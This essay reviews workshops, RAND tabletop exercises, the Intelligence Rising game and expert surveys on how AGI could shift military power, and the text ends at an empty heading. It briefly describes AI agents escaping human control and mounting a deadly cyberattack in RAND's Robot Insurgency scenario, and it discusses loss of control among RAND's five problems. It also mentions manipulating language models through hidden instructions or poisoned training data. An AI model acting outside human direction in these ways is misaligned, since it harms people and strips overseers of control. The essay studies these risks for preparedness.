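# AGI and military power: what published workshops, exercises and surveys agreed and disagreed on, 2023 to 2026

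## What these meetings and surveys are, and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts across most cognitive tasks. Since 2023, think tanks, universities and governments, most of them American, have brought defense practitioners and AI researchers together to discuss how AGI would affect military power. Most of these discussions concern how soon and how far the military balance would change if one country reached AGI first. That country's lead might be overwhelming within weeks, or it might amount to very little if its armed forces took ten years to use the technology and its rivals had it in two.

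Nobody can run that experiment, so organizers collect judgments. A convening is any workshop, roundtable, tabletop exercise or survey of experts they set up for this purpose. A readout is the summary they publish afterwards.

### Workshops, exercises and surveys

At a workshop or roundtable, invited experts discuss a subject chosen by the organizers, in panels or small groups. The organizers often send out background papers beforehand. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a two-day meeting at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, attended by over 50 people from policy, military and scientific backgrounds. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) contains the proceedings of a narrower workshop on steps, such as hotlines and advance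 notifications, that rival states take to avoid misreading each other. The format is good at bringing out reasons, because a nuclear planner and an AI engineer can question each other's assumptions on the spot, but it is poor at showing how many people hold a view.

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision makers responding to a scripted scenario. The largest published series comes from RAND, a U.S. research organization that has long worked on defense. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 players meet for two hours and need no preparation. In the sessions it describes, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on an emergency set 12 to 18 months in the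 future, and they debate what to recommend. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and they debate again. Each session is called a run, and RAND repeats each scenario with different players. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run.

An exercise can show what experienced people want to know before they act and which judgments their advice depends on. It cannot show how likely the crisis is, because the crisis is written into the script. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, players learn halfway through that uncontrolled AI agents carried out a cyberattack. Their responses are evidence about readiness for such an attack but not about how likely one is. Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness, not prediction. The scenario closest to the question of who reaches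 AGI first is Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it.

An expert survey puts the same questions to many people separately, so readers can count how many gave each answer. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran the main one for the Institute for Security and Technology, a U.S. think tank, and reported it in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They invited 350 people and got 111 completed questionnaires, each with more than 70 questions. The survey also recorded each person's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, by asking for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it. Respondents chose most answers from a list the researchers had written in advance, without having to argue for them or hear objections to weak ones. The researchers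 recruited through their own professional networks and by referral, so the percentages describe the people who answered, not the national security community at large.

### What a readout leaves out

Many of these meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* summarizes one such meeting, a Canadian government workshop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) covers another, a roundtable in the U.S. Capitol. The rule makes officials franker, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether a remark about, say, submarine detection came from a submariner.

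Workshop readouts also leave out numbers, relying on phrases like "several speakers" and "participants broadly agreed". With about 80 people in the Capitol, "several" could mean four or twenty, and readers can't tell which participants agreed and which said nothing.

Some reports also blur participants' views with the organizers' own, which is harder to notice. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted their scenarios from a background paper that participants had received beforehand, and put the discussion itself in an appendix. They invited comments on a draft but warn that the final text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by atomic scientists in 1945, drew its policy options from the panels and from its own later analysis. At RAND, notetakers recorded both the capabilities that players asked for and those that the discussion seemed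 to imply. The survey team used large language models to help find themes in the written answers, then read the full answers to check the result. These practices are legitimate, but they mean that "participants wanted X" can mean either that somebody asked for X or that an analyst reading the notes concluded that X would have helped.

The opening note of the Federation of American Scientists' AGI readout mistakenly describes a different event, a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology. The body describes the correct event, held on September 18, 2025.

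### AGI, superintelligence and the kinds of lead

The definition of AGI given at the start compares AI with human experts. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that significantly surpasses humans across all domains. Organizers draw the line between AGI and ASI in different places, and some barely distinguish them.

RAND's Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, used "AGI" for both human-level and superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota define AGI as matching or exceeding human proficiency on most or all relevant cognitive capabilities, and ASI as far exceeding it, to the point that it might outdo all of humanity combined. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about "AGI-like" systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in *all* domains,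 which is a stricter test than "most". A system that wrote software and planned logistics superbly but failed at some ordinary kind of reasoning could pass the "most" test and fail the "all" test. So two people with identical expectations about the technology could give different dates for AGI, and someone who says in a RAND exercise that AGI would be decisive may mean what the Canadian workshop called ASI.

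At the Capitol roundtable, speakers tried to describe AGI without comparing it to humans. One described it as general mental labor that can grow to the equivalent of millions of programmers. Another called such systems "deception machines" that would leave governments in permanent uncertainty, and a third used the term only for AI that can greatly speed up AI research itself. Each description raises a different military concern. A few respondents to the 2026 survey said AGI and ASI are not useful ideas for policy.

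Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run AI models. It comes up often because it determines how many copies of a model can run. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. None of those programmers would be superhuman individually, so the model's power would come from the number of copies.

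Three further terms describe what a country might gain. A first-mover advantage is the benefit of reaching a capability before rivals do, and it may be brief or lasting. A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough to let one state impose its will on a rival great power. A software-only advantage is a military lead that comes from better AI models without new weapons, factories or forces. These terms overlap. If a country used a new model to read a rival's military communications for three weeks, until the rival changed its systems, it would have an advantage that was both first-mover and software-only, but far from decisive. The sharpest dispute in this literature is over whether a software-only advantage could ever be decisive.

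### Two meanings of "diffusion"

Much of the argument is about how fast AI "diffuses", a word with two meanings. One is adoption, in which a military's forces start using an AI capability that is already available. That takes purchasing, testing, training, new doctrine and a good deal of persuasion. The other is spread, in which rivals and other actors acquire the first developer's capability by theft, imitation or independent discovery.

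The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report uses "diffusion" in both senses. It describes China's strategy as the diffusion of AI across existing industries, meaning civilian adoption. It also lists diffusion, along with miscalculation and escalation, among the risks of U.S.–China competition, where the word most naturally means spread.

The difference matters because the two pull in opposite directions. Slow spread makes a lead last longer. Slow adoption by the leader delays the lead and can destroy it. A rough calculation shows how. Say the leading country's military needs *A* years to put a new capability into use, a rival obtains the same capability *S* years after the leader, and the rival's military then needs *B* years to put it into use. The leader's forces have the capability to themselves for

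*S* + *B* − *A* years.

If the rival is one year behind in the laboratory but needs three years for adoption where the leader needs five, the answer is minus one, meaning that the rival fields the technology a year before the country that invented it. If both militaries are equally slow, *A* and *B* cancel out and the lead still lasts *S* years, but starts later than expected. If software alone were enough, with almost nothing to build or reorganize, both adoption times would shrink toward zero and the lead would depend on spread. Armed forces adopt technology in pieces, not on a single date, so the sum is only a way of keeping the ideas separate.

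Readers can misunderstand forecasts about "diffusion" because the word can mean either how armies adopt a technology or how it spreads from one country to another. Two experts who both say "diffusion will be slow" may therefore disagree completely about the value of being first. If one expert says it will be slow and another says fast, they may still agree that armies adopt technology slowly and that secrets leak.

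The word "first" causes the same trouble, because the first country to invent a technology may not be the first to adopt it. Mitre, citing Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, told the Senate that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave that June, links a possible "decisive strategic advantage" to the first *adopter*.

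### RAND's five hard problems

Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd set out five "hard national security problems" in a RAND paper in February 2025, and Mitre presented them to the Senate the next month. This list is the closest the field has to a common vocabulary.

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind.
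2. Systemic shifts in power. Here no single weapon matters. As militaries adopt AGI at scale, it changes the terms on which they compete: whether it is easier to hide or to find, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether command works better from the center or from the edges.
3. Nonexperts able to build weapons of mass destruction. AGI might explain the steps to people who lack the training. Mitre grants that knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it, but he argues that advances in related fields are making the practical work easier too.
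4. Artificial entities with agency. An AI system might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily restore it.
5. Instability. The race toward AGI might itself bring on a conflict, whether or not anyone wins it.

The first two problems assume different answers to how soon and how far AGI would change the balance of power. A wonder weapon would change it suddenly and favor whoever got there first, while a systemic shift would take years and favor whoever adapted best. The fifth problem could arise before either happens, because it depends on what governments believe. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act early, even if the advantage would never have come.

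Mitre also warned that progress on one problem may make another worse. A crash program to build the first wonder weapon would make the race less stable, and handing powerful models to every unit to speed up adoption would give thieves more places to steal them from.

Later meetings discussed many of the same topics, sometimes under different names from RAND's. The Capitol roundtable had separate discussions of biological weapons, military research, the balance of power and loss of control. The Canadian workshop, held the day after Mitre testified, added two dangers not named in RAND's list: people could gradually hand over decisions to machines, and a single unchecked actor could use AI to rule everyone else.

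### The convenings

Several entries in the table below combine more than one event or paper. Each of the two RAND exercise rows covers multiple runs of one scenario. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws together six roundtables, including the AGI meeting in the Capitol. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a series of signed papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, edited by RAND and University of Pennsylvania scholars, so each argument can be attributed to whoever made it.

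Only the Ottawa workshop took place under a non-US government, and every survey respondent was based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the Federation of American Scientists' roundtables and supported the survey. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Organizer | Format | Held | Published | Size | Readout |
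|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | Workshop | By August 2023 | August 2023 | 23 named authors | Shoker and colleagues |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Workshop | January 17–18, 2024 | 2024 | Over 50 participants | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office | Workshop | March 26, 2025 | 2026 | About 30 participants | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
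| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Tabletop exercise | Two months from spring 2025 | 2025 | Four runs, 50 players | Smith and colleagues |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | Tabletop exercise | By October 2025 | October 14, 2025 | Six runs | Predd and colleagues |
| University of Pennsylvania and RAND | Signed papers | By September 2025 | September 2025 | Six contributors | Kreps and colleagues |
| Federation of American Scientists, AGI | Roundtable | September 18, 2025 | January 2026 | About 80 participants | Federation of American Scientists |
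| Federation of American Scientists, full series | Six roundtables | 2025–2026 | May 2026 | Over 300 participants | Federation of American Scientists |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Expert survey | April 30–July 15, 2026 | September 2026 | 111 respondents | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |

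## The workshops and games of 2023 and 2024

Within a year of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, American organizers were bringing AI developers, officials and defense analysts together to talk about AI and war, although the published accounts of these early meetings barely mention AGI. Participants in two workshops in 2023 looked for ways to keep AI from starting a war by accident, and those at a third in January 2024 discussed who stood to gain from competition in AI. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers in Britain and the United States also ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game about a race to build the most advanced AI.

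### The 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab invited people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to design measures to reduce the danger foundation models pose to international security. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In their account of the workshop, Shoker and colleagues give no date or headcount. The named authors come from AI companies, universities and think tanks, and some participants chose to remain anonymous, so readers can't tell what the government participants contributed.

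Participants worried mostly about misperception. One example in the proceedings is the U.S. warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. In the authors' account, the ship's Aegis air-defense system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew stuck with the first reading. The commander of another ship nearby had correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted the Aegis more than his own judgment. The authors argue that faster and more opaque AI would make such mistakes harder to catch.

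The workshop produced six proposals, and participants or authors saw a difficulty with each.

- Crisis hotlines would let a government explain who or what had caused an incident. But a hotline needs someone to pick up, and in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the U.S. defense secretary.
- A shared database of AI incidents would cover failures that bear on international security. Participants couldn't settle what counts as an incident, or why anyone would report one accurately.
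- System cards are documents in which a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found. Outsiders usually can't check them, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do.
- Watermarks and provenance records would show which images and texts came from AI. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text, and ordinary image compression can remove some from pictures.
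- Joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's dangerous abilities) and joint tabletop exercises would teach rivals about the risks and about each other's procedures. Where trust is low, even an exercise is hard to organize.
- Companies could share the datasets they use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. U.S. export law restricts some of the weapons-related information that such datasets might contain.

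Participants also pointed out that diplomats can't offer assurances about capabilities they don't know their own country has, and that countries behind in AI may expect any agreement to keep them behind. In a summary that September, Shoker and colleagues wrote that all six measures still lacked a path to implementation.

The proceedings do not address whether better models would give one country a military lead. They leave out cyber operations because the subject deserved its own forum, and so exclude the kind of attack that Mitre later used as his example of a wonder weapon. Two passing remarks come close to the question. Some participants feared that machine learning could improve sensors enough to expose the submarines that allow a country to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The proceedings also express doubt that restrictions on chips would be enough to prevent misuse, because better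 algorithms, fine-tuning and open models would let capabilities spread anyway.

### The CNAS workshop on military AI guardrails

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held its workshop just after the Pentagon announced Replicator in late August 2023, so probably in September. Replicator was a program to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. An attendee described the day in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, had granted CNAS $100,000 for the project and advised another fund to add $100,000 for the workshop, which is a reason to treat its enthusiasm with some caution.

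Participants included current and former U.S. policymakers, active and retired senior officers, diplomats, academics and people from leading AI companies. They met under the Chatham House Rule, with some parts, including a dinner with a senior U.S. official, entirely off the record. CNAS had sent them a draft paper on uncrewed aircraft and vessels in the Indo-Pacific over the next 5 to 15 years. They considered what rules the United States and China could agree on to keep an encounter between such machines from turning into a war. These included whether an autonomous vessel should signal that no person is steering it, whether some waters should be off limits, and whether states could promise that their armed machines would never fire first.

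The draft treated remotely piloted and autonomous systems as one category. The difference between them lies in software, which a rival can't inspect from a distance. A navy could therefore make its fleet more autonomous, and perhaps more capable, through an update that satellites would not detect, so other countries might misjudge how far it had adopted AI. Founders Pledge does not discuss this consequence.

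The afternoon exercise was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the area. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who ran the exercise, divided participants into groups and asked how the crisis might go depending on which confidence-building measures were already in place. Founders Pledge does not describe the groups' answers, but the attendee thought the exercise exposed several places where the draft needed work. One participant guessed that people spent more hours on confidence-building for uncrewed systems that day than everyone combined had spent on it before.

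The finished paper, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), recommends amending U.S.–China agreements to cover uncrewed systems, agreeing on standard signals, keeping nuclear weapons off these systems and creating a way to indicate that an operator has lost control of one. (This is a much smaller problem than the loss of control that worries AI researchers.) It also acknowledges that such agreements have not always prevented confrontations. Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after the two navies had signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border before deadly clashes began there in 2020, though their troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, which may have saved lives.

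The CNAS paper does discuss military advantage, but it uses "first-mover advantage" to mean the benefit of shooting first, not of inventing first. The paper argues that in naval combat with missiles, a smaller fleet that lands a surprise salvo can become the larger fleet within minutes, and that AI could further shorten the time for decisions. This gives both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis even if neither is ahead in AI. For 2029 to 2039, the paper assumes that the rivalry continues without war, that no treaty seriously limits uncrewed systems and that a growing share of them become autonomous. AGI is not among its assumptions. Founders Pledge reports that frontier AI came up "at times" at the workshop.

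### The Livermore workshop, January 2024

The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore asked broader questions. More than 50 participants from the United States and allied countries held panels on the future of AI; Russia and China; U.S. allies; smaller states and armed groups; competition; nuclear stability; and governance.

Buchanan and colleagues report that participants thought it was too early to identify immediate uses for large language models in national security missions. The models made up facts, and attackers could manipulate them through hidden instructions or corrupted training data. The summary says these problems "will prevent" the U.S. government from integrating the models into such missions, but does not say for how long. Participants saw more promise in science, and noted that various kinds of AI were already playing a growing role in maintaining the nuclear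 stockpile, in biosecurity and in advanced manufacturing. Companies were less hesitant about military uses, and five months earlier Shoker and colleagues had cited products that Palantir and Scale AI were offering to defense customers.

Participants agreed that AI had advanced faster than expected and still had room to grow. They disagreed about whether the pace could last into the late 2020s and early 2030s. Panelists expected AI in the early 2030s to be vastly more powerful if progress continued as expected, but they also saw limits in chips, energy and money. According to the summary, compute had been doubling every three and a half months, and GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train. Doubling that fast means growth of about elevenfold a year and 1,250-fold in three years, which would turn a $100 million training run into a $125 billion one if computation never got cheaper. Computation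 does get cheaper, but not nearly that quickly, so panelists thought further progress might depend on making models more efficient.

Because of these costs, panelists expected states and a handful of companies to keep control of the most advanced AI. They did not think anyone could keep a lead permanently, because open-source models, which anybody can download and modify, would let rivals follow quickly. Much of the workshop was about "second movers", countries that let others pay for an invention and then copy or adapt it. Panelists cited Iran's drone exports, Turkey's uncrewed aircraft and North Korea's cloning of Windows software in the early 2000s as examples. Participants did not settle whether coming second would put Russia at a permanent disadvantage on the battlefield or give it most of the benefits at a much lower price.

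Military adoption of AI looked hard for everyone. The United States, China and Russia were all short of skilled people and struggling to integrate the technology. Russia had had limited success in Ukraine with uncrewed vehicles, command systems and cyber operations, and according to the summary, the United States shared many of its difficulties. U.S. allies faced an extra obstacle because classification and export rules kept most of them from joining programs like Replicator. China had an advantage because its leaders could order people to adopt a technology and its military could draw on civilian investment, but its censorship rules held back its language models.

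The panel on competition asked whether winning was possible and whether any strategic advantage in AI could last. Panelists thought it premature to name a winner and suspected that the idea of winning might confuse more than it clarified. They thought trying to monopolize AI would be futile, and they distrusted the usual measures of who is ahead, such as spending, patents and numbers of PhDs. They believed the influence that comes from setting global standards could last. That answer concerns diplomacy, and Buchanan and colleagues do not estimate how much a lead in AI would help in a war. They write that China wants a "clear decisive advantage in AI", but by this they mean a lead in the technology, not the power to impose terms on the United States.

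The nuclear panel judged that AI competition and the use of AI in nuclear command posed little risk to stability, but that AI would upset stability if it made one side's nuclear forces much easier to destroy in a first strike. Whether it would do so depends on whether AI helps more with finding those forces or with hiding them, and the panelists expected it to help with both. It might improve underwater sensors, for example, but it could also run a decoy that sounds like a submarine, and seawater limits how far signals travel regardless of the software. The Livermore panelists were more cautious on this point than the people at the 2023 workshop who had feared a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide.

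One aim of the meeting was to help technology developers and security experts understand each other, but the summary doesn't show where the two groups disagreed. It mentions debates about pace, open-source models and whether safeguards can keep up, without identifying which group took which side. The closest it comes to showing a disagreement between them is a complaint about analysts who combine "AI" with some hostile group and some related technology and announce a new threat. Participants wanted these analysts to ask what the tool is, what data it needs and who would be trained to operate it. The complaint sounds like it came from the developers, but security experts could have made it too.

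### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game with teams, scores, dice and conditions for winning. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. The journal *Futures* published the study in 2025.

A game usually has four teams: the U.S. government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and either a Chinese company or a second American one. A game lasts four or five hours on average, and each turn represents two years.

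1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Without knowing what the others have chosen, each team commits to at most two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a blockade. It also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. It may keep its actions or its research secret.
3. The facilitator decides what happens, taking all the teams' choices together. Each team has scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, and a budget, and the facilitator uses these, often with a roll of the dice, to judge whether an action succeeds.
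4. New technologies create "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment. Concerns that nobody deals with lower a score for global stability.

The top of the technology tree is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI or a broad collection of AI services. The designers define AGI as a goal-driven agent, without reference to human experts. A team that deploys either kind of system must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

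Most of the players were not defense practitioners, and many were working or training in AI development or AI governance. The facilitators list games for students, university courses, think tanks, AI companies and two insurance companies, and five at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. No client is listed as a government or a military, although three are listed only as "other". Of the 43 games, 27 took place before ChatGPT came out, so the results reflect earlier expectations more than the 2024 publication date suggests.

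#### What the facilitators saw

Races were destabilizing. Teams usually formed national blocs, and in "quite a few" games the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The facilitators were more worried about war after running the games. They argue that a government facing a rival's imminent breakthrough will feel justified in attacking unless it already has some guarantee of survival.

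Good endings almost always required cooperation, which was rare. Negotiations late in the game tended to fail for lack of time. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody often cheated.

Companies and governments wanted different things. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did, and they tended to ask for concessions, such as favorable regulation, in return for cooperating. When the US government and a company formed a partnership late in the game, the company often decided when to deploy its system while the state provided armed protection. Companies also spent much of the game urging governments to take AI safety seriously, then cut corners on it near the end.

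Capabilities changed quickly, and governments reacted late. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules when the companies were close to radically transformative AI.

Unlike the two 2023 workshops, the games also produced observations about how long a lead lasts. Teams stole research in almost every game, and surprisingly often one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power. The second bloc could then steal what the first had built, sometimes on the last turn, and several teams often reached the top of the tree together. Occasionally a team gained a decisive advantage through cyber power alone, before anyone had built radically transformative AI. Conventional force mattered mostly around Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against the island mainly because it needed compute.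 Losing those chips slowed the American companies but did not stop them.

#### What the rules make likely

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that many of these patterns follow at least partly from the game's design, and they match each pattern with the rules behind it.

| Pattern | Rule that favors it |
|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act |
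| AI advances very fast | The designers set progress faster than their own median estimates |
| Stability falls, for example from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | Neglected concerns and hostile actions lower the score |
| Theft wipes out a research lead | A higher cyber score improves the odds of stealing research |
| Agreements collapse | In some games the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will cheat |
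| Elections disrupt U.S. policy | A dice roll settles a U.S. election every two turns |
| Uncoordinated races end badly | One unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone |

The last rule makes a good ending much less likely when several teams deploy separately. If each system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, the world has a 70 percent chance of a good ending when one team deploys. When three teams deploy separately, all three rolls must succeed, and the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The reward for cooperation is built into the rules, so the games can't be evidence that cooperation matters as much in reality, though it may well.

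The designers sped up AI progress to make players consider that AI might arrive sooner than they expected, and partly to keep the game's politics familiar. They later found that this faster timetable matched real events better than their own forecasts had. That supports the timetable, but it was still an assumption built into the game.

The choices that the rules left to players are more informative. Facilitators offered teams the option to delay deployment in almost every game, but no team ever chose to delay over imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew the arguments for doing so. Players representing China and its technology company usually sat together and planned as one team without being told to. Even these choices need careful interpretation. Delaying gives up a chance to win the game, and the harm it would prevent is imaginary. Most players were also Europeans and North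 Americans, who seemed less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. The facilitators' impression that China behaved more consistently and took safety more seriously is therefore mainly evidence of how Westerners imagine China.

The records are also thin. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, and the study mostly gives frequencies in words such as "often" and "a large minority". The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up the results with a fourth author. They acknowledge that this could steer the stories.

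### What these cases asked about AGI

Of the four, only *Intelligence Rising* presented its participants with AGI, and play ends once a team deploys it. Dice and the facilitator's closing story then determine what follows, so players never had to decide how an army would use AGI or how long its owner would stay ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that the first state to get radically transformative AI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, or at least appear to, and they use this to explain why the runner-up attacks. Players acted on that belief, but the games did not test whether it is true. The rules Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe also have no separate stage for military adoption, so a team could not lose its lead because its army was slow to adopt AI.

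The Livermore panelists, by contrast, discussed how closely competitors would follow a leader, how slowly AI would be integrated and how long a lead would last, but only for the AI that existed in early 2024 or that they expected to grow out of it. They doubted its military usefulness because models made things up and institutions took a long time to absorb new software. Buchanan and colleagues record no discussion of whether AI as good as a human expert would remove those obstacles, for instance by writing and testing the software that connects it to a military's existing systems.

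## RAND's exercises with a simulated National Security Council

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises start closer to the deployment of AGI than the game *Intelligence Rising*, which ends when a team deploys it. In one exercise, an American company tells the government that it has built AGI and wants help, and the players have about an hour to decide what to recommend to the president. Some of the players have held senior government jobs.

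### How the exercises work

The method is older than the current interest in AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, from the 1990s, drew on exercises about attacks on the computer systems that control electric power, money flows, air traffic, and oil and gas. Several of the AGI scenarios involve threats to the same kinds of systems.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* why RAND revived it. They consider the effects of AGI so large, and so uncertain in their details, that the U.S. government probably can't handle them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so RAND tries to find out beforehand what officials would need in one. Its analysts search the notes of each session for the judgments the players' advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they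 had, and the "playbooks" (plans written and tested ahead of time) they wanted to have ready.

After the opening briefing, players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared. Each player represents a department's interests, but nobody asks them to imitate a real secretary of state or defense. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players whether they still agree with their earlier advice. Some sessions add "backcasting", in which players work out what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.

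RAND's designers write the courses of action that players receive, so a recurring recommendation may have been one of those options. The designers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between the four runs of Robot Insurgency, so the runs are not exact repetitions.

The exercises are set 12 to 18 months ahead, which matters more for the question of military power. Players assume that technology and world politics have changed only where the script specifies, and that today's vulnerabilities remain. The armed forces in the game are therefore today's. A military that needs five years to adopt a new technology would barely have started. The exercises can show how officials react to the prospect of a lead in AGI, but they cover almost none of the slower work of turning AGI into military strength.

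RAND pays for much of this work with its own income and with gifts. The donors Smith and colleagues list include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have long funded work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. If the money has an effect, it is more likely to influence which crises RAND writes scenarios about than what players say during the exercises.

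The series has grown since Girven counted 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours in October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports "hundreds" of simulations, whose participants include policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The readouts in the table below also cover 52 runs, but not the same 52, since some took place as late as May 2026. If "hundreds" means at least 200, these readouts cover at most about a quarter of the runs.

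| Scenario | Runs | Published | What the script establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | October 14, 2025 | China starts a crash program to reach AGI; an American company then claims to have reached it |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | October 22, 2025 | An unexplained cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be responsible |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | March 2026 | China fields a superior AI for cyber operations |
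| Viral Uplift | 10 | April 6, 2026 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic; states and other groups race to get similar weapons |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | November 16, 2026 | Advanced AI severely disrupts the economy |

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario that deals most directly with being first to AGI. In turn one, the U.S. intelligence community reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program intended to achieve AGI within 12 months. That is 2,000 times what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. In turn two, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support. Its latest system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

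#### Whether to believe the claims

Players had to judge a technical claim in each turn. China's deadline implied a claim about what its money could buy in a year. American intelligence could be right that Beijing had approved the money even if Beijing was wrong about what it would buy. The company made its claim explicitly, and the people making it stood to gain if officials believed it.

The officials in the scenario have little ability to check either claim. Players wanted the government to get better at understanding frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems in the United States and abroad. They also wanted a framework for working with the companies that develop it as the technology became more powerful. Girven lists credible technical verification among the themes that recurred across the six runs.

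In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry, having found that governments in the simulated crisis relied on whatever information the developer chose to share. They suggest that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain more. In Two Moonshots the company asks for help, so officials could use that leverage, for instance by making support conditional on letting government testers examine the model.

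#### What was holding companies back

Players debated which bottlenecks were slowing AI companies down. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

These remedies work at different speeds. A government can move money in weeks if it has to and open an archive almost as quickly, but power plants and transmission lines usually take years, even with permits in hand. Players who took the 12-month Chinese deadline literally could therefore expect little from energy reform in that time. Such reform makes more sense as preparation for a long competition, or for the period after AGI arrives, when electricity and chips would still limit how many copies of the system a country could run.

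A company that trains a model on classified data becomes a more valuable target for spies, and the model may reveal some of that data. This illustrates Mitre's warning that progress on one AGI problem can make another worse, since sharing classified data is meant to extend the American lead but would also make a theft more damaging.

#### Whether being first would last

The players also debated, but did not settle, how exactly U.S. security would suffer if China reached AGI before an American firm did. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI brought a lasting first-mover advantage and what long-term benefits its use would bring.

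Testers with access to a model can find out within days whether it writes better attack software than any human team, but no test of the model can show how soon rivals will catch up or how fast each military will adopt it. Those questions are hard to answer quickly. The government would need good intelligence about Chinese laboratories and an honest estimate of its own ability to adopt new technology. The honest estimate may be harder to get, because the agencies would be assessing themselves.

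#### How beliefs shaped the advice

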